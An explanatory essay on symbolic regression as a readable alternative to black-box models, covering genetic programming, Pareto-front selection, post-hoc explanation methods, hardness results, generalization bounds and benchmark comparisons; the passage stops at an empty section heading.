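# Symbolic regression as an interpretable alternative to black-box models

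## What symbolic regression is and why a readable formula is wanted

Symbolic regression is a kind of machine learning that searches for a mathematical formula to fit a set of data. The user supplies a table of measurements and a list of building blocks, such as addition, multiplication and the logarithm, and the program returns one or more explicit equations. Most applications so far have come from physics, where a short equation is often the goal. Doctors and banks have reason to want a readable formula because their predictions affect individual people, and many of the models available to them are too complicated for anyone to follow.

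In ordinary regression, the analyst fixes the form of the equation and the computer fits only the constants. If the analyst chooses y = a + b·x, the computer finds the best a and b, even if a straight line suits the data badly. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. *Interpretable scientific discovery with symbolic regression* (Makke and Chawla, 2024) illustrates the difference with the force F between two particles that carry charges q₁ and q₂ and are a distance r apart. A linear model, F = θ₀ + θ₁q₁ + θ₂q₂ + θ₃r, is easy to read, since a negative θ₃ means that the force weakens with distance, but it has the wrong form. A neural network can fit the same data closely, but it passes the inputs through many layers of nonlinear transformations, so the relationship can't be read from its weights. An ideal symbolic regression would return k·q₁·q₂/r², which is Coulomb's law, with the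 constant k fitted to the data.

Symbolic regression starts with a library of operations and the set F of all functions that can be built by combining them. The task is to find the function in F with the smallest loss, for instance the smallest sum of squared differences between prediction and measurement. Even a tiny library gives a large F. With addition, subtraction, multiplication and the numbers 1 and −1, one can build every polynomial in x with whole-number coefficients. F is also discrete. The slope of a line can be adjusted gradually, but no small step leads from x + 2 to x·2, so the computer has no gradient to follow from one form to the next. The search is NP-hard.

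Programs of this sort go back to the late 1970s, when Patrick Langley developed BACON, which rediscovered versions of Coulomb's law and Galileo's pendulum law by applying rules of thumb to idealised data. In 1992 John Koza popularised genetic programming, a method that breeds formulas by trial and selection and still dominates the field. Eureqa, which Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University released in 2009, brought the technique to a wider public, helped by a demonstration in which the method found conserved quantities of a chaotic double pendulum from measurements alone. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023), Eureqa later became a closed commercial product and scientists mostly stopped using it. The paper describes PySR, a free program that Cranmer first released in 2020 and that many researchers now use.

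### How genetic programming finds a formula

Most programs store a formula as an expression tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. The tree for x·x has a multiplication sign at the top and an x on each of two branches, which makes three nodes. The tree for 5.99·x − 6.95 has five. The number of nodes is the formula's size, which is the usual proxy for how hard the formula is to read. Trees are also practical because any branch can be replaced with another and the result is still a valid formula.

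Suppose the data are five points, with x running from 1 to 5 and y equal to 1.1, 3.9, 9.2, 15.8 and 25.1. Genetic programming starts with a population of random formulas, represented as trees, most of which fit the data poorly. The program scores each formula, here by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between its predictions and the data.

The next step is to select which formulas reproduce. A common method is the tournament, which draws a handful of formulas at random and lets the best one reproduce. By the defaults in PySR's *API Reference*, a tournament has 15 entrants and the best one wins with probability 0.982. If it loses, the runner-up gets the same chance, and so on. This randomness keeps some weaker formulas in the population, and these may contain useful pieces. For the same reason, PySR makes room for a new formula by deleting the oldest one, whereas a simpler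 scheme would delete the worst. Cranmer adopted this rule because it keeps the population from converging too early on one mediocre formula.

Crossover swaps branches between two parents. For example, 4.09·x has an error of 11.7 on the five points. Swapping its 4.09 with the x in x + 2 produces two children: x·x, with an error of 0.022, and 4.09 + 2, a constant with an error of 99. Most swaps don't turn out this well, and specialists have argued for decades over whether crossover is worth using, as Aldeia (2025) recounts in the doctoral thesis *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*. PySR uses crossover in under 3% of steps and relies on mutation for the rest.

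Mutation makes a random change to one formula. It may replace an operator, slightly change a constant, insert or delete a node, or swap in a different variable. Changing x·x to x + x, for example, raises the error from 0.022 to 60, so the new formula will probably lose its next tournament. Progress depends on trying a very large number of mutations and keeping the rare improvements.

A formula can have the right form but the wrong constants, so a program that judged forms before fitting their constants would discard good ones. The line 2·x + 1 has an error of 50.9 on the five points, but fitting its two constants gives 5.99·x − 6.95, with an error of 2.94. Koza's early programs relied on randomly drawn constants. PySR periodically runs a standard numerical optimiser over the constants. It also simplifies the algebra, but only occasionally because, Cranmer explains, a redundant expression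 can be one step from a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but a single mutation turns it into x·x − x·y, which might fit the data well.

The search has no natural end, so the user sets a number of rounds (100 by default in PySR), a time limit, or a target such as an error below one in a million from a formula of fewer than ten nodes. The program then returns the best formula it has found, though a better one may exist.

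*Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare* (Ferguson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that search for formulas without breeding them. One neural approach trains a network whose units are ordinary mathematical functions and then reads the formula off the network, though the formula tends to be long. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a network to write formulas symbol by symbol. Transformers, the architecture behind chatbots, can learn from huge numbers of artificial formulas and then write one for a new data set almost at once, but they do poorly when the new data look unlike the training examples. Bayesian methods start with a probability distribution over trees, update it with the data and sample from the result, which also gives a measure of uncertainty. Exhaustive methods try every formula up to some size,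 which works only when that size is small.

Some recent symbolic regression methods use language models. In the usual loop, which the software paper *TNLearn* (2026) describes, the model proposes formulas in reply to a prompt, a numerical routine fits their constants, and the best formulas go into the next prompt as examples. *SymbolicLM* (2026) trains a language model specifically for symbolic regression.

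### The Pareto front and how to choose from it

A search normally ends with a list of formulas of different sizes, and somebody has to choose. Four candidates for the five points show what the choice involves:

| Formula | Nodes | Mean squared error | Prediction at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.02 (the mean of y) | 1 | 74.7 | 11.0 |
| x·x | 3 | 0.022 | 36 |
| 5.99·x − 6.95 (the best line) | 5 | 2.94 | 29.0 |
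| A quartic through all five points | 17 | 0 | 41.1 |

The Pareto front is the set of formulas that no other formula beats on both accuracy and size. The line is off the front because x·x is both shorter and more accurate. The mean is on the front because no other one-node formula is more accurate, and the quartic is on it because no other formula here has zero error. A real search would add more formulas to the front, such as x·x + 0.02, which has five nodes and an error of 0.0216, slightly lower than that of x·x.

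Most people looking at this table would pick x·x. Going from one node to three cuts the error by a factor of more than three thousand, and adding more nodes barely reduces it further. The quartic has five constants, enough to fit the measurement noise exactly, and as a result it predicts 41.1 one step outside the data, where x·x gives 36.

This judgement is harder to write down as a rule. PySR offers three rules. "Accuracy" picks the formula with the lowest error. "Score" picks the one with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per added node. "Best", the default, picks the formula with the highest score among those whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest. All three pick the quartic in the table above because its error is zero. That makes its score infinite, and it also leaves the quartic as the only candidate under "best", since 1.5 times zero is still zero.

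The rules do work well on the demonstration in PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data*, the program's home page. That example has 100 points and no noise, and the ten-node formula with zero error is the true one. With noisy data, zero error suggests that the formula has fitted the noise. One common remedy is to cap the formula's size. With a limit of ten nodes, the quartic never enters the list, and the default rule then picks x·x, even when x·x + 0.02 is also on the list. PySR's standard cap of 30 nodes would still allow the quartic. The other common remedy is to hold back some of the data to test the formulas. Here, a sixth measurement near 36 would settle the choice in favor of x·x over the quartic.

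Node count is only a rough measure of complexity. Cranmer points out that a dilogarithm, obscure to most people, may look commonplace to a particle physicist, so PySR lets the user set the complexity of each operator. Aldeia describes a measure that multiplies complexity as operations nest inside one another. By the weights in that thesis, x·x scores 24 and the quartic, written in its nested 17-node form, scores about 120,000, though the quartic has less than six times as many nodes. Aldeia also warns that anything beyond roughly 10 or 20 nodes may strain a human reader, so formulas near PySR's default size cap may be hard to read.

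### Black-box models and explanations after the fact

A black-box model is one in which a person cannot follow how the input leads to the output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes functions that are too complicated for any human to understand from functions that their owners keep secret. Large neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees are black boxes of the first kind.

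The common response is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, an approximate account of its output produced by a separate method after training. LIME, a popular method, varies the inputs slightly around a single case and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the black box's outputs. SHAP, probably the best-known method, uses the Shapley value, a way to divide a payoff fairly among players in cooperative game theory.

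To illustrate SHAP's arithmetic, suppose a model's average prediction of default over all loan applicants is 10%. Filling in one applicant's debt raises the average to 18%, filling in only the missed payments raises it to 20%, and filling in both raises it to 30%. Debt therefore adds 8 points if it is filled in first and 10 if second, so its SHAP value is the mean of the two, 9. Missed payments add 10 or 12, so their value is 11. The two values sum to 20 points, the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) rates SHAP as better grounded in theory than LIME, which is unstable because it generates its neighbouring cases at random.

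Different explanation methods give different answers for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used explanation tools in their daily work. Of these, 21 had often come across conflicting explanations. One recalled a loan denial where one method showed bankruptcy counting towards the denial and another showed it counting against. In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

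Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because many of the methods compute different quantities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this point about the median rank correlations that Krishna and colleagues measured, which were below 0.5 between methods that users treat as interchangeable. Disagreement is informative only when the methods share the same baseline and the same way of filling in missing inputs. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it does little for the person who has been refused the loan or the data scientist who has to pick one of the two charts.

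Even a single method can give different explanations of the same classifier. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a classifier fixed and sorted age into bins before computing the explanations. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of cases. Yet in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the set-up, the SHAP values changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when the researchers ran it again. The paper also proves that binning in this way is equivalent to applying SHAP to rounded inputs, so SHAP's arithmetic is not at fault. But somebody who reads that age added so many points to a risk cannot see that the figure depends on a decision about bins.

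Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. If it matches nine times out of ten, one explanation in ten is wrong, and nobody knows which. Even when its predictions match, it may use different information from the black box. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear approximation to COMPAS, found that the approximation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may well depend on race only through age and criminal history. Because the formula is secret, outsiders cannot easily check.

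A short formula can be read directly, so the reader doesn't have to trust a second model to explain it. If a risk score is debt multiplied by missed payments, there is still no unique way to divide the score between the two factors, but the reader can see how they combine and doesn't need to divide it.

What people want from such a formula depends on their job. A lender who has turned down an applicant wants to calculate the score by hand from the applicant's figures and identify the figure that would have had to be different (in some places the law requires reasons). A bank's model checker, who looks for faults before the bank relies on a model, wants to compare the formula with what the bank already knows. The checker might ask whether predicted risk falls as income rises, or what happens when a variable in the denominator approaches zero. Clinicians already use formulas such as the Cockcroft–Gault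 equation, which estimates kidney function from age, weight, sex and blood creatinine and has nine nodes before the adjustment for sex. They want to be able to question a new formula. Ferguson and colleagues note that a formula that predicts well but contradicts established medicine may point to a fault in the training data. Clinicians also know things about the patient that no database holds, and must see what a formula leaves out to correct for it.

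### Other models that a person can read

Symbolic regression is only one way to get an intrinsically interpretable model, meaning one that a person can read directly. A sparse linear model is a weighted sum of a few variables. A small decision tree reaches a prediction through a short series of yes-or-no questions. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up one learned curve for each variable and a few terms for pairs of variables, and a reader can inspect each curve on a chart. Short rule lists are also interpretable, and Rudin reports that a list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs.

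These models differ in the shapes they can express. On the five points above, the best tree with a single split has an error of 15.4. It predicts 4.7 for x up to 3 and 20.5 for any larger x, even x = 600. An EBM can follow the five points much more closely, but its curve normally stays flat beyond the last of them. An EBM also has trouble with Coulomb's law, because the force depends on a product of three variables and each EBM term covers only one or two. A formula expresses that product in a few symbols, and it can also extrapolate well. Ferguson and colleagues trained several kinds of model on the first half of a ball's flight, and symbolic regression predicted the second half well, while a linear model, a random forest and a simple neural network did not. They warn in the same article that high-degree polynomials can be badly wrong outside the data, as the quartic is.

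This flexibility makes more work for the reader. Someone who has learned to read one EBM can read the next because they all have the same layout, but each formula has its own structure and has to be worked out afresh. Two formulas can even look entirely different and be the same function. Ferguson and colleagues give the example of the Chebyshev polynomials, which can be written with cosines or with square roots and powers. Seeing that the two versions agree takes some knowledge of complex numbers.

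Researchers disagree about whether models must give up accuracy to be readable. Krishna and colleagues assume that complex models often predict better. Rudin calls the necessary trade-off a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful variables. She cites a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set and the larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them. This is one project, reported by an advocate of interpretable models. Ferguson and colleagues, who would like doctors to try symbolic regression, say its value over other machine-learning methods in healthcare "remains unproven".

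## What theory says about searching for formulas and keeping them simple

A short, accurate formula helps a doctor or a lender only if a program can find it. Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* that no program can always find the best formula quickly unless P equals NP. Here "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed answer quickly. A quick method for an NP-hard problem would give a quick method for every problem in NP, including thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems that researchers have failed to solve quickly for decades. Most computer scientists think that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

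### What the hardness proof covers

The proof turns a number puzzle, unbounded subset sum, into a data set. The puzzle is to decide whether given whole-number weights can add up to a target if each may be used any number of times. The weights 6, 10 and 15 can make 31, with one of each, but no combination makes 29. Virgolin and Pissis write such a puzzle as a single row of data, here x₁ = 6, x₂ = 10, x₃ = 15 and y = 29, and allow only addition and the variables. Every formula is then a sum such as x₁ + x₁ + x₃, and a formula with zero error exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that always found the best formula quickly would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly, and the puzzle is NP-hard.

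Constants would spoil this, since the formula "29" fits the row perfectly. Virgolin and Pissis therefore add a second row in which every variable and the outcome are zero, so any formula that fits it must have a constant of zero.

The 2022 theorem covers a problem far from what PySR users do. Its proof concerns only the error on the training rows, puts no penalty on size and needs no operation except addition. The theorem still applies to symbolic regression in general, because the user chooses the library and a general method has to work for every library, including this one. But the search is easy in some libraries when only training error counts. With multiplication and free constants, a computer can quickly write down a polynomial that passes through any set of points with different inputs, as the quartic did for the five points earlier. That polynomial has zero training error but isn't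 a useful formula. In a rich library, then, the difficulty comes from also wanting a short formula, which the theorem doesn't require.

The puzzles are also hard only when the numbers are long. If the target has four digits, a computer can check every total up to it in a fraction of a second and mark the ones the weights can reach. One row of blood pressures or incomes, recorded to three or four digits, can't encode a hard puzzle.

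Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, objected that sums of variables are too simple to represent expressions like sin(x² + 2x³), and offered a second proof meant to cover all expressions. They represent the space of formulas as a graph in which each formula is a tree, and treat the search for the right formula as a Steiner problem, the NP-hard task of connecting given points by the shortest tree. This argument seems to run in the wrong direction. Proving symbolic regression hard requires turning every instance of a known hard problem into symbolic regression, as Virgolin and Pissis did. Song and colleagues instead turn symbolic regression into special instances of a hard problem, and special instances can be easy. For example, sorting numbers is equivalent to finding the shortest route through points on a line, a special case of the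 NP-hard travelling salesman problem, yet computers can sort millions of numbers in a second.

*How Hard Is Science?*, a later conference paper from 2026, gives a more useful result about what makes the problem hard. Symbolic regression programs routinely find accurate formulas even though the task is NP-hard, and the paper tries to explain why. Its main positive theorem is that the problem is "fixed-parameter tractable" in the depth or the size of the tree. This means that the running time may grow very quickly as the permitted formula gets larger, but for a fixed small size it grows only moderately with the rest of the input. Limiting the number of variables or operators that a formula uses does not help in the same way. There are already 2.5 billion ways to choose 5 of 200 variables, and the paper proves that this kind of selection is hard in a sense that probably rules out any similar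 shortcut. Even finding an approximately best formula is hard in the worst case.

Some of the paper's lower bounds on running time assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the logic problem 3SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the conjecture in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many such bounds survive in slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1990. This hypothesis rules out running times of 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1, such as 2^(n^0.99), but not every running time of the form 2^(o(n)), as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did. The theorem of Virgolin and Pissis does not depend on either conjecture.

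NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a program may still do well on most of the data that people actually have. But the user usually can't prove that no better formula of the same size exists. Virgolin and Pissis note that the methods with such a guarantee get it by searching only a restricted set of formulas. A bank, for example, can show a regulator that its formula predicts well, but it usually can't show that the formula is the best one available.

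### Counting the formulas

The search space is easy to count if the formulas contain only variables and two-argument operators. A tree with k such operators has k + 1 ends, so it has 2k + 1 nodes. The number of tree shapes is the Catalan number C(k) = (2k)! / (k!·(k+1)!). With two operators there are two shapes, (a ∘ b) ∘ c and a ∘ (b ∘ c), and with five there are 42. If each operator is one of four kinds (+, −, ×, ÷) and each end is one of n variables, the number of trees is

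C(k) · 4^k · n^(k+1).

With ten variables, the count runs away quickly:

| Operators | Nodes | Trees | Time at a million trees a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 400 | under a millisecond |
| 5 | 11 | 4.3 × 10¹⁰ | 12 hours |
| 10 | 21 | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 56 million years |
| 14 | 29 | 7.2 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ years |

The last row covers the longest formulas of this kind that fit under PySR's default cap of 30 nodes. Allowing constants and functions such as the logarithm would add more possible formulas. The longest formula in AI Feynman, a widely used test set of equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, has 40 nodes. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) counts about 1.4 × 10³² ways to label that formula's tree without changing its shape.

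*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) lists ways to extend exhaustive search beyond very small formulas. Graphics processors can test many formulas in parallel, and some programs look for symmetries or substitutions that reduce the number of variables. By the counting formula, going from ten variables to five at k = 10 divides the number of trees by 2¹¹, or 2,048.

Many of the trees are duplicates. The 400 trees with one operator give only 292 different functions, because x₁ + x₂ equals x₂ + x₁, and because x − x is zero and x ÷ x is one whichever variable x is. Longer formulas have more duplicates. The sum of six different variables appears as 30,240 trees, one for each combination of variable order and bracket placement. Removing the duplicates would help, but the number of different functions still grows exponentially with length.

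No program can remove every duplicate formula if the library is rich enough. Two formulas f and g are equivalent when f − g is zero everywhere, and in 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide this for every expression built from a few ordinary ingredients, including the sine and the absolute value. Such expressions can encode questions about whole numbers, because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. For any polynomial equation, one can build an expression E that falls below 1 somewhere if the equation has a whole-number solution, and never does if it has none. Then |E − 1| − (E − 1) is zero everywhere exactly when there is no solution. So a test for equivalence would decide which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do that.

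A computer can check whether two formulas are equivalent if they use only the four arithmetic operations, because it can put both over a common denominator and compare them term by term. For other formulas, programs compare numerical values. Aldeia developed a simplification method that groups branches of a formula's tree by their predictions, so that a short branch can replace a long one that predicts nearly the same values. The method reduced redundancy and produced simpler and more accurate formulas.

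### Does a limit on size cost accuracy?

A cap on formula size can only raise the best achievable training error or leave it unchanged, because every formula allowed under a 10-node cap is also allowed under a 20-node cap. This proves one half of the argument for an accuracy–interpretability trade-off.

What users care about is the error on new data, and there the cap can help. Nomura, Hamano and Ono (2026), in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, give an upper limit on it. Let s be the cap on the number of nodes, m the number of data points and T the number of tree structures that the caps on size and depth allow. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed formula satisfies

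error on new data ≤ training error + C₁·R·G·√(s/m) + C₂·B·√(ln T / m) + C₃·√(ln(1/δ) / m).

Here C₁, C₂ and C₃ are fixed numbers, R limits the size of the fitted constants, B limits the size of the predictions, and G measures how far a prediction can move when the constants change a little. The term with s covers the risk of fitting constants to noise. The term with T covers the risk of choosing the wrong form, since a search through more forms is more likely to find one that matches the noise by chance. Because the inequality holds for all the allowed formulas at once, it holds for whichever one the search returns.

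In the table of tree counts, ln T is 24 at five operators and 49 at ten, so doubling the length roughly doubles ln T and multiplies the term containing it by about 1.4. Doubling the amount of data would cancel the increase. Longer formulas are riskier, but the risk shrinks as data accumulate, whereas more data cannot recover the accuracy lost by capping the size too low. A tight cap may well improve predictions with a few hundred patients, but with ten million loans it is more likely to worsen them, unless the true relationship is short.

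Risk also depends on more than a formula's size. Nomura and colleagues contrast exp(exp(c₁x)), which has five nodes, with sin(c₂x) + c₃x, which has eight. At x = 2, raising every constant from 1 to 1.1 takes the smaller formula from about 1,600 to 8,300 and the larger one only from 2.9 to 3.0.

Their bound is a loose upper limit, as they acknowledge, because it allows for the worst formula in the whole set. It also assumes that predictions are bounded, which a formula with a variable in the denominator can easily violate. So the bound explains why a shorter formula might predict better, but whether one does on a given data set has to be measured.

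### The reply from Rashomon sets

Rudin's case against the trade-off rests on a different observation, which Ferguson and colleagues summarise from work by Liu and Rudin. For many data sets, a great many models predict almost equally well. If this group of models, called the Rashomon set, is large, the argument goes, it often contains a simple model, which an analyst can look for while losing almost no accuracy. Liu and Rudin conclude that analysts should boldly impose constraints such as sparsity and treat the search as interactive, improving the model by experiment.

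Noise in the outcome is one reason such sets can be large. Suppose the outcome equals some complicated function plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10, and a short formula differs from that function by about 2 in a typical case. The perfect model has a root-mean-square error of 10, and the short formula has an error of √(100 + 4), or about 10.2. Few people would give up a readable formula for that difference. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the errors would be 1 and 2.2, and the short formula would be too inaccurate to belong in the set. Whether a patient returns to hospital or a borrower defaults depends on many things that no database records, so it is plausible that short formulas can predict almost as well as complicated models in medicine and lending.

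A large Rashomon set is likely to include a simple model only if simple models are spread through the space of possible models, and sometimes they aren't. If an outcome is the sum of 100 independent variables that contribute equally, a formula of 29 nodes can include at most 15 of them, so its R² can't exceed 0.15. A linear regression on all 100 can come close to 1. No short formula is in the Rashomon set, so a better search wouldn't help. Images and sound pose a similar problem because a single pixel or sample means little, and Rudin's claim does not cover them.

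The argument concerns only what the set contains, and the hardness results above mean that a search may miss the simple formula. A set large enough to hold one simple formula may also hold several that use different variables, which is one reason repeated runs can return different answers. The simplest formula may also leave out a real effect. Kahlmeyer and colleagues point out that x² and x² + log x are indistinguishable at large x if the data are slightly noisy, though the logarithm may matter to a scientist. A lender who only needs predictions at large x could safely drop it.

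I think the reply is a reason to try a short formula, since it suggests that a simple and accurate model is likely in some settings, though it doesn't guarantee one in any. Trying takes little effort, because an analyst can fit a short formula and a black box to the same data and compare them on cases not used to fit either one.

### Bloat and penalties on size

Without a control on length, genetic programming tends to produce formulas much longer than they need to be. The trees keep growing after the error has stopped improving, which is called bloat. This may happen because there are so many more long trees than short ones. With ten variables and four operators, each further operator multiplies the number of trees by about 140, so for any given level of error there are usually far more long formulas than short ones. Random changes that don't affect the error therefore tend to lengthen the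 tree. For example, x·x + (x − x) has seven nodes and predicts exactly what x·x does with three, so selecting on error alone does not favor the shorter formula. Bloat makes formulas harder to read and slower to evaluate, and Nomura and colleagues add that it enlarges the set of forms the search chooses from, which raises the risk of fitting noise.

The simplest way to keep formulas small is to cap their size or depth. According to the formula in Nomura and colleagues, with a depth limit of four, the number of tree shapes grows by a factor of 3 per extra node instead of nearly 4. Some programs use size only to break ties between formulas with equal error. Others add a size penalty, scoring each formula as its error plus λ times its number of nodes and choosing the one with the lowest score.

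The value of λ determines which formula wins. Among the four candidates for the five points, x·x wins for any λ between about 0.0016 and 37. Below that range the quartic wins, and above it the constant 11.02 wins, which ignores x. Choosing the constant is underfitting, because the penalty has removed a real relationship.

The five points are an easy case because a tiny formula captures nearly all of their variation. Clinical outcomes often depend on many weak influences, which the penalty removes first. Suppose an outcome has a variance of 1 and ten independent factors each account for 3% of it. Adding a factor to a formula takes at least two nodes, one for the factor and one for an operator. With λ = 0.02, those nodes add 0.04 to the penalty, but the factor reduces the error by only 0.03, so the best-scoring formula contains one factor or none. Its R² is at most 0.03, while all ten factors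 together would give 0.30. The penalty therefore discards at least nine-tenths of the variance that the factors could explain.

Keeping the whole Pareto front avoids having to fix λ in advance. It can also retain formulas that no value of λ would select. If formulas with 1, 3 and 5 nodes have errors of 10, 8 and 1, the 3-node formula beats the shortest only when λ is below 1 and beats the longest only when λ is above 3.5, so no λ selects it.

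Another approach derives the penalty from the data. A talk at the Royal Society's *Symbolic regression in the physical sciences* (2025) presented a programme of exhaustive search that scores every formula by its minimum description length. This method adds the bits needed to write down the formula to the bits needed to record how the data depart from it, and prefers the smallest total. In a simple version, identifying one of the trees counted above takes 35 bits with five operators and 71 with ten. For bell-shaped noise, the bits saved by a better fit are (m/2)·log₂ of the ratio of the two mean squared errors. With 100 data points, the five extra operators therefore have to cut the mean squared error by about 39% to offset their added bits. With 10,000 points, a cut of half a percent is enough. Extra length also becomes safer under the error bound as the data grow, so a national registry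 may justify a longer formula than a single hospital's data would.

### Fitting a formula to a black box

Some researchers train a black box for accuracy and then search for a formula that reproduces its outputs, called a symbolic metamodel. In 2019, Ahmed Alaa and Mihaela van der Schaar proposed a version that builds the formula from Meijer G-functions, a family whose parameters can be set to give x, e^(−x), log(1 + x) and other functions. A computer can therefore change the form of the function gradually, as it would adjust a constant.

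Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili, in *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-Boxes Using Primitive Functions*, point out two weaknesses of the method. The trained parameters almost never produce a familiar function, so few people can read the resulting formula. And because the method captures interactions only through products of two variables, it can't represent x₁·x₂·x₃ or, for the same reason, Coulomb's law. Their own method uses five simple families of functions, among them exponentials, sines and cubic polynomials. Genetic programming arranges them in a tree, and gradient descent tunes their parameters. More recently, Morales and Sheppard (2025) combined transformers with genetic programming to distil a trained regression model into formulas.

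The black box is in some ways a better teacher than the raw data. It can label as many new inputs as the researcher likes, and its outputs don't carry the noise of individual measurements, though it may have learned some of that noise. How accurate can the formula be? Write y for the true outcomes, f for the black box and g for the formula. In each case the formula's error splits into two parts:

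g − y = (g − f) + (f − y).

The root-mean-square error over N cases is the length of the list of errors, treated as an arrow in N dimensions, divided by √N. One side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together, so

RMSE(g, y) ≤ RMSE(f, y) + RMSE(g, f).

If the black box has an error of 5 and the formula differs from it by 2, the formula's error is at least 3 and at most 7. The formula can therefore be more accurate than the black box, for example by smoothing over noise that the black box has fitted. If the differences between the two are uncorrelated with the black box's errors, the formula's error is √(25 + 4), or about 5.4.

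The inequality holds only if all three quantities are measured on the same cases, which metamodel studies don't always do. Abroshan and colleagues measure the mismatch on inputs drawn uniformly at random across the whole input space. For a model of hospital patients, such a sample would include impossible cases, such as seven-year-olds with ten pregnancies. A formula may match the black box well on average over these invented patients and badly on real ones, or the reverse. A hospital that wants the guarantee has to measure the mismatch on its own patients.

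A formula that matches a black box on every real case may still not explain how the black box works. Suppose a lender's applicants all pay exactly a third of their income in rent. A black box that uses income and a formula that uses three times the rent would agree on every applicant. But if an applicant moved to a cheaper flat while earning the same, the formula's score would change and the black box's would not. Artificial inputs that vary rent and income separately would reveal the difference.

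If the lender keeps making decisions with the black box and shows applicants the formula, the formula is a post-hoc explanation, and Rudin's objection applies because it explains only a copy of the model that makes the decisions. If the lender makes its decisions with the formula, the explanation is exact, since the formula is now the model. But then the black box has served only as a training aid, and the lender should check whether a formula fitted directly to the repayment records would have done as well.

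## Benchmark comparisons of predictive accuracy

Researchers have compared formulas with black-box models on large collections of public data sets. Most of these comparisons concern regression, where the outcome is a number such as blood pressure, rather than classification, where the outcome is a category such as "defaulted". The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for, calculated on data not used in training. A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

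### SRBench in 2021

In *Where are we now?* (2018), Patryk Orzechowski, William La Cava and Jason Moore complained that researchers usually chose the competitors for their own new symbolic regression programs, and that large comparisons of machine-learning methods mostly left out genetic programming. They tested four symbolic programs and ten established machine-learning methods on 94 real-world regression problems. La Cava and a larger group followed this with SRBench, described in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021). They compared 14 symbolic methods with 7 standard ones on 122 data sets, and used another 130 sets with known formulas to test formula recovery.

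The researchers ran each method ten times on each of the 122 data sets. In each run, they trained the method on three quarters of the rows, up to 10,000, and measured its R² on the remaining quarter. Operon, a genetic programming system that fits the constants in its formulas with a numerical optimiser, was the most accurate. It beat XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular programs for gradient-boosted trees, which are ensembles of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

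The formulas were also 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the tree ensembles. An ensemble of 100 trees with 31 nodes each has 3,100 nodes. A formula 1,000 times smaller has about three nodes and is easy to read, but one ten times smaller has 310, far more than the 10 or 20 that Aldeia thinks a person can comfortably follow.

### The Friedman sets

The data sets themselves turned out to favour some methods. As de França (2025) points out in *Alleviating Overfitting in Transformation-Interaction-Rational Symbolic Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization*, 62 of the 122 are variations on a single artificial problem, with different numbers of rows and variables and different amounts of noise. The problem comes from the statistician Jerome Friedman, who generated data from the formula

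y = 10·sin(π·x₁·x₂) + 20·(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10·x₄ + 5·x₅ + noise.

In half of the benchmark, the right answer was a formula of about 24 nodes, built from operations that most symbolic regression programs include. A tree ensemble has to approximate the same smooth surface with many small steps.

De França separated the Friedman data sets from the others. Operon ranked among the top five methods on 88% of the Friedman sets but on only about 42% of the others, where the 15 best methods did not differ significantly. Some of these methods may still be better than others, because with about 60 data sets and more than 20 methods the test can miss a difference of several places in the average ranking. But the split removes most of the evidence that symbolic regression beats gradient-boosted trees on ordinary tables. The best symbolic programs were still competitive, though the data sets were mostly small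 and training was capped at 10,000 rows.

### Small training sets

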